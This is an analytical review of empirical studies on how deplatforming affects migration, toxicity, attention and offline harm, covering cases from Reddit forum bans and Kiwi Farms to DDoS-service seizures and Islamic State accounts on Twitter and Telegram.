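Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation, took in people from several banned forums before it shut down in December 2020. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned in 2015, with r/GreatAwakening, which it banned in 2018. r/GreatAwakening was devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of powerful child abusers plotting against Trump.

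| What users did after the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 17% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 15% | 41% |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 10% |

These are rough estimates. Monti and colleagues counted how many new people posted in the matching Voat forums in the six months after each ban, subtracted the usual rate of arrivals, and assumed the rest came from the banned forum. For QAnon, that gives 17,855 arrivals from r/GreatAwakening, where 24,569 people had recently posted. But the forum had over 71,000 subscribers, and some of the arrivals had probably only read it or had never used it. The true share of its posters who moved is therefore likely lower than the table suggests.

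The study also tracked 3,371 people who used the same name on both Reddit and Voat. QAnon users who left Reddit posted nearly as much on Voat as they had before, while r/fatpeoplehate users who left posted considerably less. QAnon users also rebuilt more of their old connections. Of the pairs of QAnon users who had commented on the same Reddit post, 16.7% also commented on the same Voat post, more than chance would produce. For r/fatpeoplehate the figure was 9.4%, about what chance would produce.

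Monti and colleagues suggest that QAnon mattered more to its followers' identity. This is plausible, but Voat had also changed. In 2015 it was tiny and had no active community of the kind the newcomers wanted, and the influx crashed its servers. By 2018 it was bigger and already had several QAnon forums. Because the study covers only two communities, it can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the changes to Voat.

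Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied how the same events affected six of Voat's general forums, on subjects such as gaming, technology and humour. After the 2015 ban, newcomers spread into these forums and mostly talked to each other. The number of active users peaked at 11,267 that July, then fell to between 2,000 and 3,000. Average toxicity doubled, from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the 2018 ban, QAnon followers mostly gathered in forums of their own, and toxicity in the general forums levelled off.

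So a site that already has a place for the newcomers may keep their community together with less disruption to its other users. *B* also includes harm to those other users, which a count of migrants would not include. However, the study treats everyone who first posted after a ban as a newcomer, wherever they came from. Toxicity also rose gradually, with no consistent jump at the bans, so Voat's lax moderation alone could have produced much of the increase.

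In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) counted posts and comments in the matching Voat forums for 90 days before and after each ban. The total rose from 180 to 46,750 for r/fatpeoplehate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for r/GreatAwakening. The r/GreatAwakening sum after the ban works out to about 400 a day on Voat, compared with around 10,000 comments a day on Reddit before it. These daily figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Voat data leave out replies to comments and QAnon followers also posted elsewhere. But the gap is so large that even this unusually loyal community probably produced less on Voat than it had in its old forum.

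Some of the activity stayed on Reddit. Monti and colleagues tracked QAnon users and found that 70% of those who kept using Reddit posted in r/The_Donald after the ban, though some may already have been doing so.

Ahmed also checked how often people on Voat talked about moving there. In the r/fatpeoplehate forum, such talk fell from 3.8% to 0.6% of posts and comments while their total number rose sharply. Talk about migration is therefore a poor measure of migration, which is a reason for caution about studies that count mentions of rival sites.

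### Why attention to a person can fall while activity doesn't

Bans on famous people look much more successful than the Parler shutdown. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) covers 165 bans of 101 people between 2016 and 2021. After a year, the bans had reduced Google searches for these people by an estimated 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and views of their Wikipedia pages by an estimated 43% (24% to 57%). Neither measure depends on which social media site a person uses, so interest that had moved to Rumble or Gab could still show up.

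The comparison group was people whom platforms banned later. Attention usually spiked just before a ban, so the researchers measured changes from a baseline three months earlier. They argue that the scandal behind a ban could only have increased interest in the person, so the true effect is at least as large as their estimate. That isn't certain, because a scandal can also make someone lose the job or invitations that kept them in the news.

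Temporary bans had about the same effect as permanent ones, although the estimate of the difference is very imprecise. The researchers suggest that people who return from a temporary ban may behave more cautiously. Some of the lost interest might have faded without the bans, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall across so many bans.

These results and the Parler study are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 1,000 people each watch an hour of political video a day, and 300 of them spend that hour on one commentator. A platform bans him, 50 people follow him to a fringe platform, and the other 250 watch someone similar instead. His audience has fallen by 83%, but total viewing is still 1,000 hours a day.

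Many people who search for a controversial figure have just come across his name, whereas devoted fans already know where to find him. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that bans mainly reduce attention from people who encounter such figures by chance. Someone might see Alex Jones on Twitter without looking for him, but people who watched him on Parler had sought him out. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture by following both kinds of audience through the same ban.

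Removed groups can lose an enormous number of casual followers. Buntain and colleagues cite Britain First, a British far-right group that had 1.8 million followers on Facebook but only 12,000 on Gab after Facebook and Twitter removed it. Many of the 1.8 million probably paid little attention in the first place, so the drop exaggerates the loss of active support. A small audience can also donate generously. Zhong and Zhang, in *Subdued but Unbroken*, cite research in which YouTube creators who moved to the video site BitChute saw a surge in bitcoin donations.

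### When displacement is high and when it is low

Removed users tend to move to another site when they sought out the banned material deliberately, can't return to the old site, and have a working alternative where others like them already post. They are also more likely to move if they expect the removal. In Ahmed's data, activity in the Voat forum for r/CringeAnarchy began to rise before Reddit banned the original. Fewer users move when most of the audience is casual, the old platform still offers plenty else to do, and the alternative is small or unreliable.

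It is hard to say which of these conditions matters most, because they usually occur together. Parler's users met nearly all of them, and r/fatpeoplehate's users met few. The best evidence for any single condition probably comes from Gettr in January 2022, when Rogan's departure affected everyone on the site at once and the users who left were those who could go back to Twitter.

A group can stay together even if few of its supporters move to other platforms. Zhong and Zhang analysed over 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right group whose official accounts Twitter removed in August 2018. The supporters still on Twitter remained about as cohesive as before, and may have sought out wider networks. Supporters had little need to move, because Twitter had left their accounts up.

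If people carry on because they have a ready alternative, acting against several sites at once should work better than acting against one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend this based on the Parler result, but their study can't test it because it covers only one shutdown. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms survived a coordinated attempt of roughly this kind, so acting against several sites at once doesn't guarantee success.

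## Whether the users who carry on become more extreme

A ban can make a group smaller but more extreme. Critics of deplatforming often predict that casual members will drift away while the committed ones move somewhere with fewer rules and get angrier together. Several studies have found that a community's posts became more toxic after a move. There is less evidence that the individual members changed, and much of that evidence compares what they wrote under one site's rules with what they wrote under another's.

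### Changed membership and changed members

A community's average toxicity can rise after a ban because its moderate members left or because its remaining members became more toxic. If the rise comes entirely from departures, the ban didn't make anyone more toxic.

In a hypothetical forum of 80 moderates and 20 hardliners, each moderate writes 10 posts a week, 5% of them toxic, and each hardliner writes 20, 30% of them toxic. The platform bans the forum, and 20 moderates and 15 hardliners move to a new site, where they post as often as before.

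| | Posts a week | Toxic posts | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1,200 | 160 | 13% |
| After, if nobody changes | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| After, if 40% of hardliners' posts are toxic | 500 | 130 | 26% |

Even if nobody changes how they post, the share of posts that are toxic rises by half while the number of toxic posts falls. If the hardliners do get angrier, the share doubles, and about half of that increase comes from the change in membership. Even then, there are fewer toxic posts than before the ban.

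The mix of users can also change on the platform people move to. Average toxicity in Voat's general forums doubled between 2015 and 2018, but Tomašević and colleagues found that recent arrivals made up 60% to 80% of active users there in most periods. The number of longer-standing users fell from about 800 in 2015 to about 200 by 2020. Much of the rise in toxicity could therefore have happened without any of these longer-standing users becoming more toxic.

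To separate the two explanations, researchers have to follow the same people before and after a ban and compare them with similar people who kept their accounts.

### Two Reddit forums that built their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) covers two forums whose leaders organised a move to another site. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, an anti-feminist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and its members set up incels.co. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most users of r/The_Donald from posting there, and many went to thedonald.win. Reddit closed r/The_Donald four months later.

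The study covers 120 days on either side of each move. The researchers left out the 15 days immediately before and after the move, then fitted one straight line to the remaining daily figures before it and another to those after it. They measured the jump between the two lines at the date of the move.

| Daily figure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
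| Active users | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| Posts per active user | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

The percentages are relative to the average before the move. Some drops exceed 100% because r/Incels had been growing fast, and by the time of the ban its figures were well above that average.

The drops in activity may not have lasted. Posting on thedonald.win rose sharply after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. By late June the fitted trend line for posts had returned to about its Reddit level, though the site had roughly a third fewer active users. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of a later forum takedown, notes that the incel sites founded after the Reddit ban also grew rapidly.

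Posts per user rose after the move because the most active Reddit users moved, even though those users then typically posted less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites. They found 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels, about 20% and 13% of the new sites' users. The matched r/The_Donald users had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for the whole forum. For r/Incels, the figures were 320 and 20. After the move, the matched users' posting typically fell by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

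The drop was steepest among the users who had posted most. The researchers found this reassuring, but some decline is normal in any group selected for having been active.

The results for toxicity were less reassuring. The researchers used Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier, to score posts mentioning the groups each forum was fixated on, such as leftists or women. They counted posts scoring above 0.8 as toxic. In the r/The_Donald community, the toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 42%. Its members also used words like "we" and "us" more, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. In the r/Incels community, neither measure changed significantly.

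As in the invented forum, the number of toxic posts fell even though the toxic share rose. Just after the move, the r/The_Donald community wrote 45% as many posts as before, and the toxic share was 1.42 times as high. Multiplying the two gives about 64% of the earlier number of toxic posts. The true figure was probably lower, because members also mentioned their usual opponents less often. On the fitted trend, about 0.7 percentage points of the 0.9-point rise in the toxic share had gone after 120 days.

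Changed membership doesn't explain all of the jump, because the toxic share of posts by the matched r/The_Donald users also rose, by about 32%. Among matched r/Incels users it rose by 10%, which could be due to chance, although their use of hostile words increased significantly.

The 32% is probably too high because it covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post on each site, which inflates the result when people post less on the new site. For example, someone whose posts are 2% toxic might write 100 posts on Reddit and 20 on the new site. They are included only if at least one of the 20 is toxic, so their toxic share on the new site has to be at least 5%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also pooled all the matched users' posts, which avoids this problem, and they report that this analysis confirmed the change.

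### Angrier people or looser rules

Someone can write more toxic posts without having become more extreme, simply because the new site allows them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the rise in toxicity in the r/The_Donald community came from the loss of Reddit's moderation.

Posts also became more toxic when users moved from banned Reddit forums to their replacements on Voat. Monti and colleagues compared the same people's posts in both places and found that the share of toxic posts rose from 28% to 36% among QAnon followers and from 25% to 35% among r/fatpeoplehate users.

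If anger about the ban were the main cause, toxicity should have risen most among people who were upset enough to quit Reddit. It did for QAnon followers, rising 10.3 percentage points among those who quit and 7.5 among those who kept using Reddit. But among r/fatpeoplehate users, it rose only 5.2 points for those who quit and 10.5 for those who stayed. Voat's lax rules are a simpler explanation for why people who were still willing to use Reddit were much ruder on Voat. Anger may also have contributed among QAnon followers, but the study has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much.

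Moving to another platform can also make people sound milder. According to Cima and colleagues' summary of *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, politically polarised Twitter users were less toxic on Gettr because they had less contact with the other side there. Toxicity scores therefore depend partly on whom people are talking to, so a user's score can fall while their views stay the same.

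These problems affect one of the studies that critics of deplatforming could most easily cite. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) looked for Gab users who had been suspended from Twitter or Reddit. They matched accounts by profile name, then trained a classifier to predict whether two accounts belonged to the same person. It classified 3,074 of the 4,790 Twitter matches they tested as belonging to the same person. They then compared users' posts on Twitter or Reddit before the suspension with their posts on Gab after it.

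According to the paper's summary, these users became more active and more toxic. Toxicity did rise overall among people from Reddit. But among people from Twitter, about 60% were slightly less toxic on Gab, and about 20% were much more toxic. These percentages don't show how individuals changed, because they come from comparing the spread of scores on one site with the spread on the other. If one person's score rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and another's fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the spread would stay the same.

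Ali and colleagues had no comparison group of people who kept their accounts. They also didn't know why the platforms had suspended these users, some of whom may have been spammers. The study is better evidence about audience size. The users suspended from Twitter had an average of 7,764 followers there and 167 on Gab.

### People who already used both sites

Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, avoided the change of rules by tracking 30,444 people who already had accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Twitter suspended 2,200 of them, of whom 745 were actively posting on Gab. Mitts compared what these people wrote on Gab before and after the suspension.

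Classifiers scored each post on a 0-to-10 index of hate speech and support for white supremacy. The suspended users' average score was 2.62 before their suspension and about 17% higher over the following 90 days. But hate speech was rising across Gab in those months, which included a presidential election and the Capitol riot. Mitts therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the suspended users with people who had posted similar amounts of hate on Gab but kept their Twitter accounts.

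Over the first 30 days, the suspended users' scores rose by 0.45 points more than the comparison group's, or about 17% of their starting level. Over 90 days, the extra rise was 0.30 points, or 11%, and was only borderline significant. The extra rise was smaller when the suspended users were compared with everyone who had kept their Twitter account. It was 0.26 points over 30 days and 0.15 over 90, and the 90-day figure was not significant. The effect therefore seems to have weakened with time, much as the backlash on Facebook did.

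This is the best evidence here that a ban can change what people write, but two features of the analysis leave room for doubt:

- The model pools tens of thousands of observations and has no separate term for each person. If the most hateful of the 745 users began posting more on Gab once they had lost Twitter, the average would rise even if nobody wrote any differently. That is a membership effect in another form, because the same people are present but the worst of them contribute more of the posts.
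- Mitts gave the comparison users random suspension dates, while many of the real suspensions came in late September and early January. Unless the random dates followed the same pattern, more of the suspended users' "after" period would fall in the weeks after the riot, when hate speech on Gab was high anyway.

In a later account written with the political scientist Jack Snyder, Mitts reported a much bigger effect. Suspended users wrote more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab as before, while similar users who kept their Twitter accounts showed no change. The suspended users were also more than twice as likely to complain about moderation, and they mentioned hate groups on Gab more often. But a count of posts is a poor measure of how extreme someone has become, because a person who used to split their posts between two sites and now has only one will write more of everything there,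 including hate. Some of the threefold rise therefore comes from users posting on Gab what they would otherwise have posted on Twitter.

### Followers who kept their accounts

Bans might also radicalise people who keep their accounts. Social psychologists have found that people often identify more strongly with a group when outsiders attack it. Zhong and Zhang tested whether this happened to the Proud Boys' followers who stayed on Twitter after it removed the group's accounts. They used the followers' tweets from the year before the ban to forecast what would have happened without it, then compared the forecast with what happened in the year after.

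Zhong and Zhang describe the followers' cohesion as "largely intact" overall, but their separate measures were mixed. The followers shared links to right-wing and conspiracy sites about as often as forecast, and kept using the group's slogans. But they used fewer of its hashtags and retweeted each other less than forecast. They retweeted outsiders more, often about Trump and conservative politics. "Largely intact" is therefore a generous description, because retweets between followers are the study's most direct measure of ties within the group.

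The followers also showed no sign of becoming more extreme. The share of their tweets containing hateful language did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. But the researchers excluded 16,289 of the original 43,677 followers because their accounts were private or Twitter later suspended them. The results may therefore leave out people who reacted by breaking Twitter's rules, as in the study of Alex Jones's supporters. Other events could also have affected the remaining followers. The group's leader resigned in November 2018, and prosecutors charged several members after street fights that October.

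### Whether a smaller, more extreme group is more dangerous

In Binghamton University's *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity*, Jeremy Blackburn, a co-author of the Gab study by Ali and colleagues, asked whether it is worse for many people to see extreme material or for fewer people to see something more extreme.

Whether losing users reduces the total danger depends heavily on who leaves. Active users in the r/The_Donald community fell by 65% when it moved. If every member had been equally dangerous, those who remained would have had to become nearly three times as dangerous to cancel out the loss. A 32% rise in toxicity, even taken at face value, is far smaller than that. But the people who drop out are probably the least dangerous. If they had accounted for only a tenth of the danger, an 11% increase among the rest would cancel the benefit.

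So the claim could be true even if membership falls sharply, but none of these studies has the evidence to test it. Researchers would need to follow the same people across sites, including those who changed their names, and compare them with similar people who kept their accounts. They would also need to measure behaviour closer to violence than rude language, such as making threats, choosing targets or recruiting for attacks, and estimate how many newcomers the ban kept from joining. A group that can't recruit may become less dangerous over several years even if its current members get worse. Whether bans change the amount of offline violence is a separate question with its own evidence.

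Toxicity scores are a weak measure of whether users become more extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their measures and real-world harm is unclear. A polite message giving someone's home address could score close to zero, well below an angry rant about a politician. The scores are also easy to manipulate. Ali and colleagues cite a test in which changing "moron" to "mor.on" cut a sentence's Perspective score from 0.93 to 0.12.

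Studies that score only public posts also miss the private conversations where planning is most likely to happen. *Resistance is Far-Right from Futile*, by Kountz, Yachin and colleagues, examined 69 conversations about bans from the encrypted chatrooms of The Base, a far-right extremist group, between 2018 and 2020. The bans disrupted the group, but they also led its members to work together on new ways to keep going.

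## What happens when a whole site is forced offline

When Reddit closes a forum, it keeps the posts and the software, and members who want to carry on have to start again elsewhere. A standalone site is harder to get rid of, because its owner has the whole archive and can set it up again on other machines. Unless police arrest the owner or seize the machines, opponents can only cut off the services that connect the site to its visitors. There are four main ones:

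- A domain name is the address people type. The company that registered it can cancel it, but the owner can easily buy another.
- Hosting means the computers that store the site and their connection to the internet.
- Protection from traffic attacks matters to any site with enemies. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a site with requests until real visitors can't get through. A protection company such as Cloudflare receives the traffic first and filters out the flood.
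- Network carriers move data across the internet. About 15 of them form its backbone, and if they all refuse to carry a site's traffic, most people can't reach it.

Losing one of these services is temporary if another company will supply it. The owner copies a backup to a new server, points a new address at it and tells members where to go. A takedown therefore lasts only if the owner runs out of suppliers, gives up or is in prison.

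### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, founded in 2013, is a forum whose members choose people to mock and harass, often transgender or autistic people. Some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022, a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, which brought police to her home. On 22 August, she launched a Twitter campaign to get Cloudflare and other companies to drop the site.

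*No Easy Way Out* covers what followed in unusual detail. The researchers had already been collecting the forum's public posts, and gathered 10.1 million from about 59,000 users. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of visits to its six main web addresses, 11,076 tweets from the campaign, and 4.6 million posts from Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
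|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Large DDoS attack | Posts fell about 35%, then recovered the next day |
| 27–28 August | An internet provider discarded traffic to the site | Offline |
| 3 September | Cloudflare ended its protection | Posts fell about 20%; the site stayed up at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, the Russian replacement, also quit | The Russian address went down and activity dropped sharply |
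| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection company, quit | Every address was down by 18 September |
| 27 September | The forum returned | Stable for about a month |
| 23 October | Zayo, a backbone carrier, blocked it | Offline for a week |
| 30 October | The forum returned again | Mostly stable for the rest of the year |

The owner, Joshua Moon, seems to have prepared for this. According to Fortune (2022), he had registered the Russian address on 12 July, before the campaign began. DDoS-Guard was an obvious choice, since it had protected Parler for a time after Amazon dropped the site.

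Cloudflare had at first refused to act, arguing that dropping the forum would only slow it down. It changed its mind because of what it called an "immediate threat to human life". The decision drew attention to the site, increasing Google searches for it sevenfold and the number of visitors by about 85% for a few days.

Members moved to Telegram while the forum was down. At times in early October and November, forum posts and Telegram messages together significantly exceeded the number of forum posts before the campaign. Calculated the same way as for other removals, the displaced share is over 100%. But chat messages are often only a few words long, and only 2,502 people ever wrote in the channels. When the forum came back, its users quickly returned and the channels gradually went quiet. Posting on Lolcow Farm, a rival, didn't change significantly, so there is no sign of a mass move there.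 But its posts are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether some individuals had switched.

By the end of 2022, posts, threads and visits had fallen to about half their earlier levels. The study had no proper comparison group, but the forum had been growing steadily and its rival's activity was steady, so being forced offline is the most likely explanation for such an abrupt drop.

### Who left Kiwi Farms

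According to *No Easy Way Out*, about 87% of the 52,430 casual users left, while 49% of the 5,159 core users stayed. The core users were the most active and had written about 80% of the posts.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the takedown. The two groups together include all 57,589 people who had posted since 2013, so someone who wrote three posts in 2015 and then lost interest counts as a casual user who left. The 87% therefore includes nearly ten years of ordinary turnover, and some of the missing core users had probably also left long before the takedown. The paper gives the fall in active users as about 30% in one passage and about half in others, and either figure is a better guide to the takedown's effect than 87%.

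The users who stayed posted nearly as often as before. Core users dropped from about 3.5 posts a day to 3, and casual users stayed at about 2. The forum also gained roughly 1,500 new users, perhaps because of the publicity. The new users' toxicity scores more than doubled during the first two weeks of the disruption, then gradually fell to the same level as everyone else's.

### Whether the campaign failed

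The campaign failed by the standard of its slogan, #dropkiwifarms, because the forum was back within weeks with its archive intact. But activity on the site fell by half, and someone who mainly wanted less activity could fairly call that a success, especially since earlier efforts by payment companies and hosting providers had made no visible difference.

Neither reading provides much evidence about harassment. The researchers had no police reports or victims' complaints to compare with the posts, and here too the members who left may have been the least dangerous.

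The fall may not have lasted, either. *No Easy Way Out* mentions that after the study period the forum suffered more attacks and recovered quickly, "at some point reaching the same activity level as before the interruption". This could mean the level before the 2022 campaign or only before the later attacks, and the paper gives no figures. The forum then spent May to July 2023 mainly on the dark web, which requires special software to visit.

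Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, used Moon's public messages to trace how Kiwi Farms became harder to remove. Moon bought his own servers, spread copies of the site across several countries and built a replacement for Cloudflare's protection. According to Moon, no backbone carrier was still blocking the site by January 2023. Kiwi Farms stayed online in November 2025 when a Cloudflare outage took down X and ChatGPT for hours. Yen says that the forum lost traffic and visibility after Cloudflare dropped it, but gives no recent count of posts or users, so it is unknown whether its activity fully recovered.

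The pressure on the site had faded much sooner. Campaigners posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks, and almost none two weeks after that. Most of them did not resume campaigning when the forum came back online.

### Police seizures of attack-for-hire services

Police can seize web addresses and arrest the people behind them, which a Twitter campaign can't do. They have done both to websites that sell DDoS attacks, often for a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. These services aren't extremist, but researchers can count the attacks directly, whereas studies of extremist sites usually have to rely on posts.

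*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two waves of seizures. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. Police in the United States and Britain also arrested seven people. Of the 48, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a nearly identical address. But the new addresses got 80% to 90% less traffic than the old ones.

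The number of attacks fell by much less. Vu and colleagues had four sources of data, two of which were networks of decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them. They modelled the logarithm of weekly attacks, allowing for the long-term trend, the season and the seizures, so a coefficient of *c* for the seizures multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*ᶜ. For the first decoy network, *c* was −0.499, which gives a multiplier of 0.61 and so a fall of 39%. The last column below converts all four coefficients this way.

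| Data | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Modelled fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decoy network | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| Second decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Security company's alerts* | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| The services' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

*Only the type of attack that these services most commonly sell.

Attacks recovered within about six weeks. The police may not have caused all of the temporary drop, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In December 2021, when there were no seizures, the same models show falls of 37% in the first decoy network and 18% in the security company's alerts, almost exactly as large as those a year later. The other two sources showed no significant fall that Christmas, which is some evidence that the seizures had an effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on that effect.

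In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks didn't fall significantly. Most of these operators had already rebuilt once, when less committed ones quit, so it isn't surprising that they rebuilt again.

Customers had plenty of alternatives. The two biggest services to survive both waves accounted for over half of the attacks that services reported, and new small services also appeared. Someone who wants to knock a rival offline doesn't care who sells the attack, whereas a forum's members want to be with each other. This is probably why traffic to the seized services stayed low while the number of attacks recovered.

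An earlier round of seizures had a similarly short effect. In December 2018, police took 15 web addresses, and attacks fell for a few weeks. According to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), one of the seized services was back among the world's million most visited sites three days after the seizure, at an address its owner had registered that June.

Some results were more encouraging. Of the 23 services that never came back, two openly quit, with the owners selling their code or looking for ordinary programming work. British police also set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered, and users of a large hacking forum became more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a win if teenagers stopped using these services casually, even if committed criminals kept using them. But the market still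 exists. According to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix, police seized another 53 addresses in April 2026 and emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop.

### The Islamic State on Twitter

Supporters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group that once held large parts of Iraq and Syria, used ordinary accounts on Twitter and later Telegram, so the group never depended on a single site. Supporters could replace an account in minutes, so removing the network meant removing accounts faster than they could replace them.

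Twitter began suspending accounts that supported Islamic State in mid-2014 and gradually increased the suspensions. By its own count, it suspended 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and December 2017. *Disrupting Daesh* measured the results in early 2017 by following 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadists, such as the Taliban.

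| | Islamic State supporters | Other jihadists |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended within 5 days of creation | Over 25% | Under 1% |
| Suspended within 70 days | About 65% | Under 20% |

The typical Islamic State account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014. Other jihadist accounts had about 13 times as many followers as Islamic State ones. This comparison is useful because both groups were on Twitter in the same months, and Twitter put much less pressure on the other jihadist accounts. It isn't conclusive, because those accounts were a convenience sample and the Islamic State was losing territory at the time, which may also have driven away supporters.

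Under this pressure, the group could still distribute propaganda in short bursts. On 3 April 2017, the researchers found 153 accounts, nearly all run by supporters, linking to that day's new material. Only 35% were still up at the end of the following day, but by then a similar number of new accounts were spreading the next batch. Supporters had stopped trying to build a community on Twitter and were using it to share links.

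They rebuilt the community on Telegram, which had fewer users than Twitter and was harder to join, so casual readers were less likely to come across the propaganda. But channel owners could control who got in, and the researchers warn that the members may have been more committed. Twitter therefore succeeded mostly in reducing *A*, and the amount of *B* on Telegram is unknown.

### The Telegram operation of November 2019

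Telegram had also been removing the group's channels for years. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, says the company never sustained its deletions after a coordinated takedown in 2015, but Telegram reported an average of 422 bans a day in early 2018. Both could be right, because the number of bans means little without knowing how many channels remain or how quickly supporters replace the banned ones.

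Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated two large operations with Telegram, in October 2018 and November 2019. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* summarises a study of both, based on 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 operation had only a modest effect. After the 2019 operation, posting fell sharply and was still low when the study ended about a year later.

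| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifetime | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per channel per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

The short lifetimes show that Telegram kept removing channels after the operation ended. New channels were still active, though. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17,000 posts from them after the first operation and 83,000 after the second. So the overall fall must have come from the loss of established channels, which supporters only partly replaced.

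The 2019 operation was also better targeted. In an interview with CTC at West Point, a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy, a Europol official said that investigators had worked with Telegram to map the people who distributed most of the propaganda. Telegram removed 2,096 accounts and bots on 22 November, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. Police had also seized servers that the group used for storage and communication, and arrested a suspected core distributor in Spain. The Europol official added that supporters could no longer tell whether a new channel was really an official outlet. That would make rebuilding harder, but the official was not a neutral judge and was speaking less than three weeks after the operation.

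Supporters tried several other services, including TamTam, Rocket.Chat and Hoop Messenger. Europol found, according to CyberScoop, that the smaller platforms the group tried were also increasingly removing its content. CREST doesn't give a total for all of these services, so the evidence shows a lasting fall in activity on Telegram but not how much of it moved elsewhere.

### Arrests, repetition and substitutes

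*No Easy Way Out* concludes that takedowns are unlikely to work very well unless someone arrests, deters or otherwise stops the people who keep a site running. Moon's persistence fits this conclusion. He had publicly condemned members' crimes, which made him difficult to prosecute, and he had the skills to rebuild the site each time.

But an arrest doesn't always reduce activity for long. American police jailed the founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, and its trade spread to several smaller markets. Police closed RaidForums, a forum for trading stolen data, in 2022, and another man then founded BreachForums to replace it. Police arrested him in March 2023, but other members reopened the forum, and by August 2025 it had about 324,000 users. Arresting an owner works best when nobody else can or will take over.

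The evidence better supports repeated takedowns, as long as the gaps between them are short. Twitter suppressed the Islamic State on its platform for years by removing accounts within days, mostly without arrests. The police waited nearly five months between their two waves of seizures, which gave the services time to rebuild. Vu and colleagues also describe a British campaign of Google adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. For six months, attacks on British targets stayed flat while those on other countries rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

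Repeated removals can't stop people from using another platform. Twitter kept up its removals, but Telegram was available and the community moved there. When Telegram acted in 2019, the remaining options were small and increasingly unwelcoming. That operation combined sustained removals, arrests and a shortage of good substitutes, so it can't show which factor mattered most. The Twitter case suggests that steady removal is enough to keep activity down on one platform, and that the supply of substitutes largely determines whether total activity also falls.

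## Whether violence and other offline harm falls

Most people who want extremists removed from a platform hope to prevent violence, and the number of posts is only a rough guide to that. Attack counts have a big advantage over post counts because they include attacks no matter which site the attacker used, so a fall in attacks already accounts for any displacement to other sites.

The effect of deplatforming on attacks is hard to measure because attacks are rare and have many causes besides social media, such as wars, elections and policing. Platforms also tend to ban people just after an attack, when the following months would probably have been quieter anyway. No riot as large as the Capitol attack occurred in the year after Twitter's January 2021 removals, but there probably wouldn't have been one even if Twitter had done nothing.

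### How large an effect could go unnoticed

Suppose a country averages ten terrorist attacks a year, and a ban prevents one in five, lowering the average to eight. Even if nothing else changes, the yearly number will vary by chance. If attacks happen independently of each other, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average.

A researcher who compares the year before the ban with the year after should expect a drop of 10 − 8 = 2 attacks. The standard deviation of that difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(10 + 8) ≈ 4.2. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be at least about 1.96 × 4.2 ≈ 8.3 attacks. There is about a 7% chance of a drop that large, and about a 28% chance that attacks go up even though the ban works.

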